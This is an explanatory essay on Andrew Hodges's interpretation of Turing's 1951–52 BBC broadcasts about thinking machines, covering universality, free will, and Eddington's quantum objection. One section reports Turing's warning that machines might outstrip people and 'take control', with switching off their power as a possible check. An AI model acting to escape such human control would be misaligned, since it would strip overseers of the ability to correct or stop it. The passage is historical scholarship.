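# Andrew Hodges on Turing's 1951 and 1952 BBC broadcasts about thinking machines

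## What were the broadcasts, and why does Hodges's reading of them matter?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician whose work in the 1930s founded the theory of computing and who broke German naval ciphers in the Second World War. On 15 May 1951 he gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?" In January 1952 he discussed the same question on air with three other scholars in "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" In both programmes he defended the idea that a computer could think.

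Andrew Hodges, a mathematical physicist, gave the 1951 talk only a few sentences in his detailed 1983 biography of Turing. He later thought that one remark in the talk deserved much more attention. In that remark (the Eddington sentence), Turing reported the astronomer Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics rules out predicting the brain, even in theory. If Hodges is right, Turing's case for machine thought rested on an assumption about physics that Turing had begun to question by 1951.

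### The programmes and their scripts

The 1951 talk was one of five in a series called "Automatic Calculating Machines" on the Third Programme, an evening network for intellectual and cultural broadcasts that the BBC had opened in 1946. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the audience for a single Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000 in 1949, when popular shows on the other networks drew a few million. The producer, Theophilus Stephen Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic and was interested in philosophy and theology. His background may explain why the BBC listing for 15 May described the talks as covering "the history and theory of thinking mechanisms", a description that some of the speakers would have disputed.

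Turing nearly missed his chance to broadcast, according to Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studied his radio scripts, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A BBC producer, Archibald Clow, met Turing in 1950 and advised against using him because of "a definite hesitation in his speech". Clow also suspected that a bad reception for Turing's recent paper on machine intelligence had made him "excessively cautious". Clow's superior, Christopher Holme, overruled him. The remark about caution is relevant to how sure of himself Turing was, but Clow was guessing at a motive, and the producer of the 1951 talk thought Turing spoke "quite naturally and unaffectedly".

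Jones gives these dates for the series:

| First broadcast | Repeat | Speaker | Computer the speaker worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 1951 | 24 June | Douglas Hartree | EDSAC, Cambridge |
| 8 May 1951 | 26 June | Max Newman | Ferranti Mark 1, Manchester |
| 15 May 1951 | 3 July | Alan Turing | Ferranti Mark 1, Manchester |
| 2 June 1951 | 4 July | Freddie Williams | Ferranti Mark 1, Manchester |
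| 5 June 1951 | 10 July | Maurice Wilkes | EDSAC, Cambridge |

Turing almost certainly spoke third, as Jones says, though two other writers call his talk the second in the series. One is his mother, Sara Turing, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of the memoir she first published in 1959. The other is the philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introductions to the scripts in *The Essential Turing* (2004). Jones worked from the BBC's own transcripts, and he kept the same dates for Newman and Turing in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016). The scripts and listings also fit his order. Newman and Turing both referred back to what Hartree had said, and the BBC announced the next talk after Turing's for 2 June, which was Williams's date, so Newman must have spoken between Hartree and Turing. Sara Turing left Hartree out of her list of speakers, which would make her son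 second. Copeland cites her memoir for the broadcast and probably took the number from her.

The BBC recorded all five talks on discs before transmission, but none of the discs survives. According to The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts*, no recording of Turing's voice survives from any occasion. The 1951 talk survives in a BBC transcript, which clerical staff typed from the recording, and in Turing's own script. The script, eight typed sheets with his handwritten annotations, is at King's College, Cambridge (*AMT/B/5* in the Turing Digital Archive). Copeland's printed text follows this script, so a close reading of the Eddington sentence is strictly a reading of what Turing planned to say. What he said in the broadcast probably differed little, since the passages that Jones quotes from the transcript match the script almost word for word,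 though the Eddington sentence is not among them.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing spoke with Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman was professor of mathematics at Manchester and had taught Turing at Cambridge. The BBC recorded the discussion in London on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 January. It ran for nearly 45 minutes, and the BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000. The BBC repeated it on 23 January (BBC, 1952). Proudfoot points out that the speakers read prepared remarks, as was normal at the time. All four had changed the original script before the broadcast, Turing most of all, so the final text is better evidence of his considered opinion than an unrehearsed argument would have been. The BBC's archive holds the final version, and King's College holds two typescript copies, listed in the Turing Digital Archive as *AMT/B/6*.

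A third Turing talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (the '51 Society talk), is easy to mistake for the 1951 talk. Copeland says that Turing presented it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service programme made in Manchester, in which a guest gave a talk and a panel then discussed it. Copeland bases his account of the format on a 2001 interview with Peter Hilton, a mathematician who sat on the panel. Hodges, in his online bibliography *Turing Sources*, calls it only "a talk given by Turing at Manchester". The difference matters because Turing discusses Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem in the '51 Society talk. The theorem shows that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing does not mention it anywhere in the script of the 1951 talk, although Hodges has more than once written as if he did.

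### Computability, the universal machine and the imitation game

Turing's radio arguments depend on ideas he published in 1936. He wanted an exact definition of a "definite method", a procedure that a person can carry out by following instructions without any insight. His answer was an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that works along a paper tape divided into squares. At each step it reads a symbol, may erase it or print another, and moves along the tape. A finite table of rules determines what it does. Whatever such a machine can work out is computable. The endless decimal expansion of π is computable because a finite table can generate as many digits as anyone wants, but most infinite decimals are not computable.

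Turing also found particular questions that no machine can settle, such as whether a given table of rules will go on printing digits for ever. If some machine could always tell, a second machine could use it to pick out, in order, all the tables that do print for ever. The second machine could then print a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first table's output, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second table's output, and so on. It would print for ever, so its own table would have to be on the list. But its output would differ from that of every table on the list. This contradiction means that no machine can always tell whether a table will print for ever.

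The same paper described the universal machine. A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go onto a tape for another machine to read. Turing showed that a single machine, given the table of any other, can do exactly what that other machine would do. In modern terms, the table is a program and the universal machine is a computer. Real computers have limited storage, which is why Newman wrote in 1948 that "no real machine can be truly universal", but within that limit a computer can do the work of any other calculating machine. So if everything a brain does is computable, a large enough computer with the right program could do it too. In his 1950 paper, Turing guessed that a limited imitation of human intelligence would need about a billion binary digits of storage.

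That paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", came out in the philosophy journal *Mind* and contains Turing's test, the imitation game. Turing began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges written messages with them and tries to work out which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?". Hodges and Copeland both take the test to be a contest between a computer and a human being, though the wording has led some readers to suppose that the machine must imitate a man imitating a woman. Turing (1950) allowed only digital computers to take part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator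 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Wilkes, the last speaker in the 1951 series, wrote in The Spectator (1951) that August that no existing machine was "in the least capable" of deceiving an interrogator in this way.

### Hodges, Copeland and the change in Turing's mind

Turing's *Collected Works* omits the 1951 talk. Copeland published it in *Machine Intelligence 15* in 1999, with the 1952 discussion and the '51 Society talk, and reprinted all of them in *The Essential Turing*. In his preface he drew attention to the Eddington sentence. In a Hamburg lecture, *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, Hodges (2000) thanked Copeland for a "useful service" but disagreed with his interpretation of the sentence. Hodges also judged his own 1983 treatment of it too slight. He returned to the subject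 in his entry on Turing for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also wrote an essay in 2004 on what Turing might have done had he lived, and reviewed *The Essential Turing* in 2006.

Hodges places the sentence in a history of Turing's thinking that begins in 1938. In his doctoral thesis that year, Turing moved from studying how the mind follows rules to considering what it does apparently without them. Gödel had shown how to construct, for a given system of rules, a statement that the system cannot prove but that a mathematician can see is true. Turing called this ability to see the truth "intuition", and Hodges believes Turing thought it might correspond to uncomputable steps in human reasoning. The thesis also introduced the oracle, a device that supplies answers no Turing machine can compute. Turing said only that it "cannot be a machine". He did not say what the brain might be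 doing in a moment of intuition, and Hodges notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* that the word "brain" does not occur in Turing's writing of that period.

During the war, at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Turing saw machines and clerks following fixed routines outdo skilled human guesswork. From 1941 he was talking to colleagues there about mechanical chess and machines that could learn. Hodges had once placed the change in Turing's outlook around 1936, but in the Hamburg lecture he moved it to about 1941. Hodges suggests that by then Turing had decided that the brain is a machine so complicated that it only appears to follow no rules. In *Alan Turing*, a short online biography, Hodges records that in 1944 Turing was telling his assistant Donald Bayley about "building a brain". By 1945, on this account, Turing was convinced that computable operations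 were enough for everything the brain does.

The change left Turing with Gödel's theorem to answer, and he did so by arguing that an intelligent machine may make mistakes. The theorem limits machines that must never be wrong. Mathematicians are often wrong, especially when they try out new methods. If a machine may also be wrong, the theorem gives no reason to expect less of it than of a person. Turing hinted at this in his 1946 design for a computer and said in a lecture the next year that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In a 1948 report he wrote of a machine's "initiative" where he had once written of a mathematician's "intuition". Initiative needed nothing uncomputable, and it might arise when a teacher trained networks of simple parts, without anyone planning the resulting program. Where such a machine needed random choices, Turing was content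 with the digits of π, which look random but come from a fixed rule.

Hodges's history is firmest on the shift from "intuition" to "initiative" and on the argument from mistakes, since both appear in Turing's own words. The 1941 date is more conjectural, and Hodges presents it that way ("I believe", "I suggest"). His claim that Turing assumed physical processes in general to be computable also relies on what Turing left unsaid. Turing passed over the physics of the brain very quickly in 1948, which Hodges takes as a sign that he saw no difficulty there, but Turing may just have been in a hurry to get to his networks. The 1950 paper gives better support, since in it Turing answered the objection that nerves work continuously, not in discrete steps, by asserting that a digital machine could approximate them closely enough. Even so, Hodges grants that a claim about all physical action "goes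 beyond Turing's explicit words".

On Hodges's account, Turing did not bring quantum mechanics into his work on machines and minds until he wrote the script for the 1951 talk. He had known the subject since his youth, when he read Eddington and John von Neumann on it, and as a young man he had even speculated that it might explain free will.

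## How does Turing argue in 1951 that a computer could be a brain?

Turing began *Can Digital Computers Think?* by describing three opinions about the phrase "mechanical brain". The man in the street hears that computers can do things he cannot, and either supposes that they must be a sort of brain or disbelieves the reports. Most scientists know how the machines work and dismiss the phrase as "a mere newspaper stunt". Turing himself thought it "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains", and he admitted that he would not be entirely impartial.

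Turing set out to prove the more limited claim that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, every digital computer does too. With some reservations, he thought this "an inescapable fact".

### The argument and its assumptions

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A digital computer can replace any calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results.
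2. A brain is a machine of that sort.
3. So a computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

Premise 1 comes from universality. A programmer has the computer calculate what another machine would print, and the computer then prints the same answers. A computer cannot replace a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope, because their work is not turning data into answers.

Turing did not defend premise 2. He said only that the conclusion follows if we accept that real brains are "a sort of machine". A listener who believed that people think with an immaterial soul could grant premise 1 and still reject the conclusion.

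Turing also moved without comment from behaving like a brain to being one, saying that a computer that imitates a brain "will also be a brain". Copeland takes the underlying principle to be that any machine that imitates the intellectual behaviour of a human brain deserves to be called a brain, or to be described as thinking. The imitation game relies on the same principle. Copeland also notices that Turing used the word "think" more freely on the radio than in print. In 1950 Turing had called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but in the talk he used "to think" as a shorter, if less accurate, way of saying "to imitate a brain".

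How safe premise 1 is depends on what counts as a calculating machine. Copeland compares it with the Church–Turing thesis (Church was the American logician Alonzo Church), which is the claim that a universal Turing machine can do any work a clerk can do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. Premise 1 is a similar claim about machines. Copeland suggests that Turing, if asked to define "calculating machine", might have pointed to examples such as a desk calculator, or said that it is a machine that does the work of a rule-following clerk. The clerk definition makes premise 1 very safe, but premise 2 then means that a brain does nothing such a clerk could not do, which is a great deal to assume. Turing's own looser wording makes premise 2 easier to accept and premise 1 harder. A box that took in data and let the decay of radium atoms decide what to print would fit his wording, yet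 perhaps no program could calculate its output.

Turing dealt with this by adding conditions, which he said people could "quite reasonably" challenge. One was that the brain must be more like a calculator than a bulldozer. He thought this harmless because he was talking about mechanical versions of brains, not of feet or jaws. Hodges points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Turing had also used the bulldozer in his 1948 report, as an example of "active" machinery as opposed to the "controlling" kind that handles information.

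Turing also required the brain's behaviour to be "in principle predictable by calculation". He admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and at this point he mentioned Eddington.

Finally, the computer needed enough storage and speed. Turing thought the machines of 1951 might well be fast enough but were probably much too small. Engineers could fix that with a larger machine or a better way of storing information. The condition that the brain be predictable in principle carries far more risk for the argument than the other two, because engineering could not help if the brain turned out to be unpredictable.

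### Why a bigger brain needs a longer program

Universality implies that imitating more complicated brains requires larger computers, but not more complicated ones. Turing expected this to sound paradoxical. The added complexity goes into the program. A universal machine already has every basic operation it needs, so a harder task only gives it more instructions to store and carry out.

Turing explained this by comparing two men who want to write their autobiographies, one of whom has had a much more eventful life. That man needs more paper, which corresponds to storage, and has to think harder about what to say, which corresponds to programming. Running short of paper is only a technical or financial problem unless he is on a desert island. Working out what to say is the more fundamental difficulty, and it would be worse still if he were writing about something he knew nothing about, such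 as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain is like trying to write the book about Mars on the desert island, because we have too little storage and would not know what to put in it if we had more.

Turing found some encouragement in the comparison. The man on the island at least knows how to write and that books can hold most kinds of knowledge. Similarly, people in 1951 knew how to program a computer, and they had a general argument that a program for imitating a brain must exist if the assumptions held. Turing therefore said his critics' wisest objection would be that computers might be able to behave like brains, but "we do not at present know how this should be done", and he fully agreed with it. He was inclined to believe that someone would find the program, but he offered this as an opinion and said there was "plenty of room for others".

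### Lady Lovelace and the teaching of machines

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree had quoted her earlier in the series. Turing agreed that she described very well how people used computers. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, as if planning a military operation, and was happiest when there was least doubt about what would happen. But Turing thought her description did not cover all the ways computers could be used.

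Later in the talk he looked more closely at her sentence, which says that the machine can do whatever we know how to order. Turing thought it was false that the machine can do *only* what we know how to order, though readers are tempted to take her sentence that way. A computer does only what we order, unless it has a mechanical fault. But we can give an order without knowing what will result, just as we can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had expected, Turing was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something".

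The seed example shows that people can start a process whose outcome they do not understand, but it does less to show who deserves credit for the outcome. A defender of Lovelace could reply that the result was in the program all along and the programmer had failed to see it. Turing mentioned this reply and preferred his own description, but he gave no argument against the reply.

Turing had little to offer on how to write such a program. He said there were plenty of ideas, but no one knew yet which mattered, and "we have nothing worth putting before a jury". His one positive suggestion was that the process should be closely related to teaching. He thought we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as a teacher is pleased when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught him.

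The '51 Society talk gives a much fuller account of the teaching. Turing imagined a machine that would communicate by typewriter and spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge. A skilled schoolmaster would teach it without knowing how it worked inside. A mechanic would keep it running but could not teach it. If he suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons. Turing wanted this separation because a teacher who knew the mechanism could choose lessons that built up a design he already had in mind. Turing called this cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He said the rule was a test of honesty and that nobody would follow it at the experimental stage.

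The machine would learn by keeping a record of everything it had said, heard and played, with indexes for finding similar situations. Faced with a choice, it would look up what it had done before and whether the result had been good or bad. If the past cases disagreed, it could begin with a crude rule, such as going with the majority, and might work out a better one for itself much later. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to tell it which results were good.

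Turing's proposal to teach a machine is easy to separate from the argument about universality, because a taught machine only has to become intelligent in its own way and does not have to calculate what any actual brain would do. Universality gives a reason to expect that a suitable program exists, but a schoolmaster might produce one even if nobody could ever predict what a human brain would do.

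### Free will and the roulette wheel

Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a program completely determines what a computer does. Turing suggested that either our feeling of free will is an illusion, or we may really have free will but nothing in our behaviour can show it. In the second case, he conceded, a machine would be "a mere sham" however well it imitated a man. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

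This concession makes it harder to argue that a machine that imitates a brain is one. If free will is real but never shows in behaviour, a machine could pass every test and still lack something that people have. Copeland answers for Turing that the machine's free will being a sham would not affect its success in the imitation game, and that by Turing's principle such success is enough. But someone who thinks that free will matters to being a brain has no reason to accept that principle.

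Turing argued that, whichever answer is right, a machine that imitates a brain must at least appear to have free will. One way to achieve this is to let its choices depend on a roulette wheel or the decay of radium atoms. Turing said that both might be predictable, but that no one knew how to predict them.

He then said that neither device was really necessary, because it is not hard to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. Copeland illustrates this pseudo-random behaviour with two wartime German cipher machines, Enigma and the Lorenz machine, which the British called "Tunny". Turing could not have mentioned either on the air, since the codebreaking was still secret. His 1950 paper had used an example that revealed no secrets, a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough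 from its answers to predict the next one.

Turing may have believed that chance plays a part in real brains as well. Copeland quotes an interview, given long after Turing's death, in which Newman recalled Turing's "deep-seated conviction" that the brain has a roulette wheel in it somewhere. The talk does not commit Turing to this. If chance did play a part, a computer with pseudo-random digits could still behave in the same general way as a brain, but it could not predict what a particular brain would do next.

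Turing said random choices would not solve the main problem of how to program the machine, but in the '51 Society talk he proposed an experimental use for them. Each machine would have a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle some of its choices. An experimenter could then fake the tape at, say, ten places to steer the machine's development. A machine with an unaltered tape would have a one in two chance of making each of those choices anyway. About one in 1,024 such machines would make all ten, so the success of the machine with the faked tape would show what those machines could achieve.

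### The warnings about machines that outstrip people

Near the end of the 1951 talk, Turing discussed what he called the irrational arguments. He believed that many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it. In his 1950 paper he had named this attitude the "Heads in the Sand" objection and suggested that those who felt it needed consolation more than refutation. On the radio he gave them some grounds for their dislike, saying that a machine that can think might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" He thought that even if we kept the machines under control, perhaps by cutting their power at critical times, the whole human race would feel humbled.

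Turing said that pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, but we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause of anxiety. He would not offer the usual comfort that some human trait, such as writing good English or responding to sex appeal, would always be beyond a machine. He hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, because he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

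At the end of the '51 Society talk, Turing asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had begun, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. We should therefore expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel, whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. In the 1951 talk, Turing said people might still be able to switch the machines off, but he did not mention a switch here.

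Copeland calls this vision of the future "comic-strip stuff" and finds more of it in the 1951 talk, though he adds that the talk reveals Turing's "profound grasp" of what universal machines could do at a time when real computers were tiny. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) treats the lines about the power switch and the pig as irony, and takes Turing's reference to *Erewhon* as the signal. But that reference is in the '51 Society talk, and the script of the 1951 talk does not mention Butler. Turing also uses the pig and the rat to make a serious point, that another species could in principle overtake ours. Few would deny this, so only the timing is left to argue about. He had already made the same comparison with other animals in his 1948 report. He was plainly enjoying himself, but his joking is poor evidence that he did not mean what he said.

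Hodges omits the warnings from his main later accounts of the talk. In a lecture at Oxford, Hodges (2016) dwelt on the talk's effect on Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who wrote to Turing after hearing it and went on to found computer science at Oxford. The warnings are also missing from the Stanford entry and from Hodges (2008), an essay in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*. The essay describes the talk as "basically a version" of the 1950 paper with one important caveat, the condition that calculation could in principle predict the brain.

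## What does Hodges make of the sentence on quantum mechanics, and does the reading hold?

Turing's argument from universality works only if calculation could in principle predict what a brain will do. In the script, Turing reported Eddington's view that "no such prediction is even theoretically possible", because of the indeterminacy principle in quantum mechanics. He did not reply to this view and went on to discuss how much storage a computer would need.

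### What Eddington argued, and what the young Turing made of it

Werner Heisenberg published the indeterminacy principle, now usually called the uncertainty principle, in 1927. It limits how exactly a particle can have both a position and a momentum (its mass times its velocity). If Δx is the spread of its possible positions and Δp the spread of its possible momenta, then Δx × Δp is at least h/4π, where h is Planck's constant, a very small fixed number. Earlier physicists thought that someone who knew the exact position and momentum of every particle could work out the whole future. If no particle has both exactly, the exact starting values for that calculation don't exist.

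Eddington thought this mattered for the mind. In a 1932 essay on mind and indeterminism, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, he began with the old difficulty that in a deterministic universe our mental decisions would be determined too. He also believed that physics would always leave something out. *True Turing* (Daylight, 2023) describes his distinction between the "symbolic" knowledge of physicists and the "intimate" knowledge involved in enjoying a rainbow or laughing at a joke.

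Turing had once used the same physics for a similar purpose. In about 1932 he wrote a short essay, "Nature of Spirit", for the mother of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died suddenly in 1930. Cooper (2012) quotes much of it in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*. Turing argued that we cannot know the exact state of atoms and electrons, so our actions can no longer be considered predestined as eclipses are. He concluded that the human will can "determine the action of the atoms" in at least a small part of the brain. This does not follow, since physics might leave an outcome open without any will determining it. But in his entry on Turing (2002) for the Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, Hodges treats this speculation as the start of Turing's interest in how matter can embody a mind.

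### How Hodges's reading changed

In the 1983 biography, Hodges took the Eddington sentence as an echo of these youthful interests. The book also described Turing's work on quantum mechanics in 1953–54, but Hodges did not yet see how the sentence and that work might be connected. By the Hamburg lecture of 2000, he thought the sentence "a very plausible link" between Turing's work on computability and this late work in physics.

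Hodges (2002) went further in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, a lecture he gave at Lausanne in June 2002. He called the sentence the only one in all Turing's work that points to "something physical that may not be reducible to Turing machines". "Nature of Spirit" points the same way, but Turing wrote it about four years before he invented Turing machines. In an essay written in 2002 and published in 2008, Hodges said that Turing's sentence admits a "possibly fatal flaw" in the argument that the brain is a discrete machine.

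Hodges was more careful in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing* (2007), a paper based on a talk he gave in Manchester in 2004. He still wrote that the sentence "marks a change of view from 1950", but he pointed out that Turing states no view of his own, credits the objection to Eddington and "presents it as almost fanciful". He thought Turing's later physics was probably an attempt to answer Eddington, but added that "we cannot tell".

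The phrase "almost fanciful" is hard to reconcile with the script, because Turing listed predictability among the assumptions that people could "quite reasonably" challenge. But later in the talk he said the wisest criticism was that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. He seems to have thought Eddington's objection was reasonable but not the best one.

Hodges's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which he updated after Turing's centenary in 2012, keeps to the bolder reading that the sentence marks the beginning of a new field of investigation for Turing. In his 2016 lecture at the University of Oxford, Hodges said that in the 1950 paper Turing had just started on the relation between computability and physical law, which makes the break between 1950 and 1951 look less sharp.

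### Reduction and the "Turing paradox"

Hodges's case for the link starts from the standard form of quantum mechanics, which von Neumann set out in a book that Turing read in 1932. Physicists describe a system by a wave function. Between measurements it changes by Schrödinger's equation (unitary evolution), so its present form determines its later form. When someone measures the system, the wave function jumps to one that matches the result (reduction), and the earlier wave function gives only the probability of each result. Since unpredictability enters only with reduction, Hodges infers that Turing must have meant reduction. Physicists still don't agree on when or how it happens.

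Hodges's reading is sound as physics but less certain as an account of what Turing had in mind. In "Nature of Spirit", Turing had described the difficulty differently, as our inability to know the exact state of the atoms. Still, he knew von Neumann's distinction, and he was certainly working on reduction in the last year of his life.

In 1953 Turing wrote to Robin Gandy, his friend and former student, about his attempt at "a new Quantum Mechanics". He said it would not really work and invited Gandy to come the following week and put it right. After Turing's death in June 1954, Gandy described the project in a letter to Newman. Turing had joked that he could not cope with the infinitely many dimensions that quantum physicists seemed to need and would have about a hundred instead. He also had a slogan, "Description must be non-linear, prediction must be linear". Schrödinger's equation is linear,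 meaning that when two wave functions are added, each evolves as it would alone. Hodges therefore takes the slogan to call for an essentially new theory.

Gandy also explained in his letter what he called the "Turing Paradox": continual observation should stop a quantum system from changing. Suppose a system starts in state A and, left alone, changes completely into state B in one second. In between, it is in a mixture of the two, which we can picture as an arrow turning steadily through 90° from A to B. If someone measures the system when the arrow has turned through some angle, the chance of finding A is the square of the cosine of that angle. If the result is A, reduction puts the arrow back at the start.

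With N evenly spaced measurements in the second, the arrow turns through only 90°/N between one measurement and the next. The chance of finding A every time is cos²(90°/N) multiplied by itself N times:

| Measurements in one second | Turn between measurements | Chance of A at each measurement | Chance of A every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9° | 0.976 | 0.78 |
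| 100 | 0.9° | 0.9998 | 0.98 |

The last column approaches 1 because, over short intervals, the chance of a change grows with the square of the waiting time. With ten times as many measurements, each interval is a tenth as long and the chance of a change in it is about a hundredth as large, so the total chance falls to about a tenth.

Turing and Gandy put the paradox to one or two theoretical physicists, who "rather pooh-poohed it", saying that continual observation is impossible. Gandy replied that the standard textbooks did not include this, and that the paradox at least showed a fault in the theory as physicists usually presented it. Physicists now call the predicted behaviour the quantum Zeno effect.

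Hodges concludes from this work that Turing was probably looking for a theory in which reduction was predictable and computable. Calculation could then, in principle, predict what a brain does, and Eddington's objection would fail. But the passages Hodges quotes from Gandy's letter do not mention brains or computers, and the paradox does not itself make reduction any more predictable. Turing may have gone back to fundamental physics simply because it interested him. In his last postcards to Gandy, in March 1954, he hinted at ideas about relativity and particle physics under the heading "Messages from the Unseen World", an allusion to Eddington.

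If Hodges is right about Turing's aim, it was the opposite of Roger Penrose's. Penrose, who supervised Hodges's research in mathematical physics, argues that mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of rules could establish, so the brain must do something uncomputable. Unitary evolution is computable, so he looks for the uncomputable part in reduction, which he believes follows an unknown law and is not really random. Turing would have been looking for a law of reduction to keep the brain computable. Hodges thinks both men nevertheless treat the question as important, when most scientists do not. In 1932 Turing had been closer to Penrose, since on Hodges's reading he imagined an unknown quantum law that accounted for the human will.

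### Copeland, oracles and the roulette wheel

Copeland connects the Eddington sentence with chance. In his introduction to the talk, he notes that Turing does not say whether he himself thinks the brain is predictable. Copeland relies instead on Newman's recollection that Turing believed the brain has a "roulette wheel" in it, which "seems to indicate" that Turing thought of the brain as a partially random machine. Turing had defined this in his 1948 report as a machine that has several possible operations at some steps, with a random process determining which one it performs. If the digits of π determine the operation instead, the machine only appears to be partially random.

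According to Hodges, Copeland's 1999 preface also linked random elements with Turing's oracle. The mathematical basis is that a program is a finite string of symbols, so all possible programs can go into one numbered list, while there are too many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s for any such list. If someone tossed a fair coin for ever, the probability of getting a sequence that a program could generate would be zero. So a machine with real chance in it could print something that no Turing machine can, and a brain with a real roulette wheel would also go beyond the computable. Copeland has also written about researchers who hope to build machines that can compute more than a universal machine, and has suggested that "the real Turing" would not have thought their goal impossible.

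Hodges answers that Turing does not mention oracles in the talk and had never counted them as machines. Turing also never connected oracles with randomness, for which he thought the computable digits of π were good enough. Hodges adds in his 2007 paper that random digits give no useful knowledge. An oracle could tell us whether a given program will ever stop, but a coin toss would be right only half the time.

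Hodges also objects to the idea of reading an uncomputable number off some physical quantity. Every uncomputable number agrees with some computable number to as many decimal places as we like, so only an infinitely precise measurement could tell them apart. In practice, he says, gravitational waves from a distant galaxy would wipe out all but the first few places.

The script supports Hodges on oracles, and Copeland leaves them out of his introduction to the talk in *The Essential Turing*. Newman's roulette wheel is harder to dismiss, because if Turing was happy for the brain to contain real chance, he had less reason to want a quantum mechanics without it. But we can't tell from Newman's words whether Turing meant real chance or something that only looks like it.

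In the 1951 talk, Turing allowed that the decay of radium might be predictable, although it is a standard example of a quantum event that nobody can predict. So he was not ready to treat Eddington's principle as final, which fits Hodges's suggestion that he later looked for a predictable theory.

### Predicting a brain and passing for one

In the Lausanne lecture, Hodges said that Turing "exceptionally" did not resort to pseudo-random imitation in the Eddington sentence. This is true of the sentence, but later in the same broadcast Turing said that a machine could appear to have free will without any real randomness. Whether that also answers Eddington depends on what the computer has to do.

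If a quantum event in a woman's brain decides whether she orders tea or coffee, with equal chances, no calculation can tell us what she will order tomorrow. But a computer that uses the digits of π can choose tea about half the time, and someone who does not know the rule will see nothing odd in its choices. The imitation game requires only answers of the right sort, but Turing's argument from universality requires prediction, because the computer is supposed to print the same answers as the machine it replaces.

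Turing had already relied on this difference in his 1950 paper, when he discussed the objection that the nervous system is continuous and does not work in discrete steps. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so a digital machine, which has to round its numbers, could soon diverge from the brain. As another example of such sensitivity, Turing wrote elsewhere in the paper that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

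Turing's answer used the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print. But if asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among numbers close to 3.14, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

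Hodges describes this answer in two ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says Turing simply asserted that a program could approximate the brain as closely as desired. In the 2007 paper, he says Turing's answer was that a discrete machine could imitate the brain's function if random choices were added. The second description is closer to what Turing wrote. If it is right, Turing had given up exact prediction by 1950, and the Eddington sentence is less of a change of view than Hodges suggests.

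Even so, Turing added a new point in the 1951 talk when he named quantum mechanics as a possible obstacle, an objection he left unanswered. In his 1948 report he had considered how physics limits computers, including the speed of light and the errors that heat can cause, but not quantum mechanics.

"Possibly fatal flaw" is too strong under standard quantum mechanics, in which measurement results are random and a computer can calculate their probabilities. Eddington's principle would then stop a computer from doing exactly what a particular brain does, but not from behaving as a brain might. The phrase would be fair if the results only looked random and really followed an uncomputable law, as Penrose believes, or if a will directed the atoms, as Turing had supposed in 1932. In either case, replacing the atoms with the digits of π would leave out what made the brain's choices intelligent. Turing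 did not raise either possibility in the talk.

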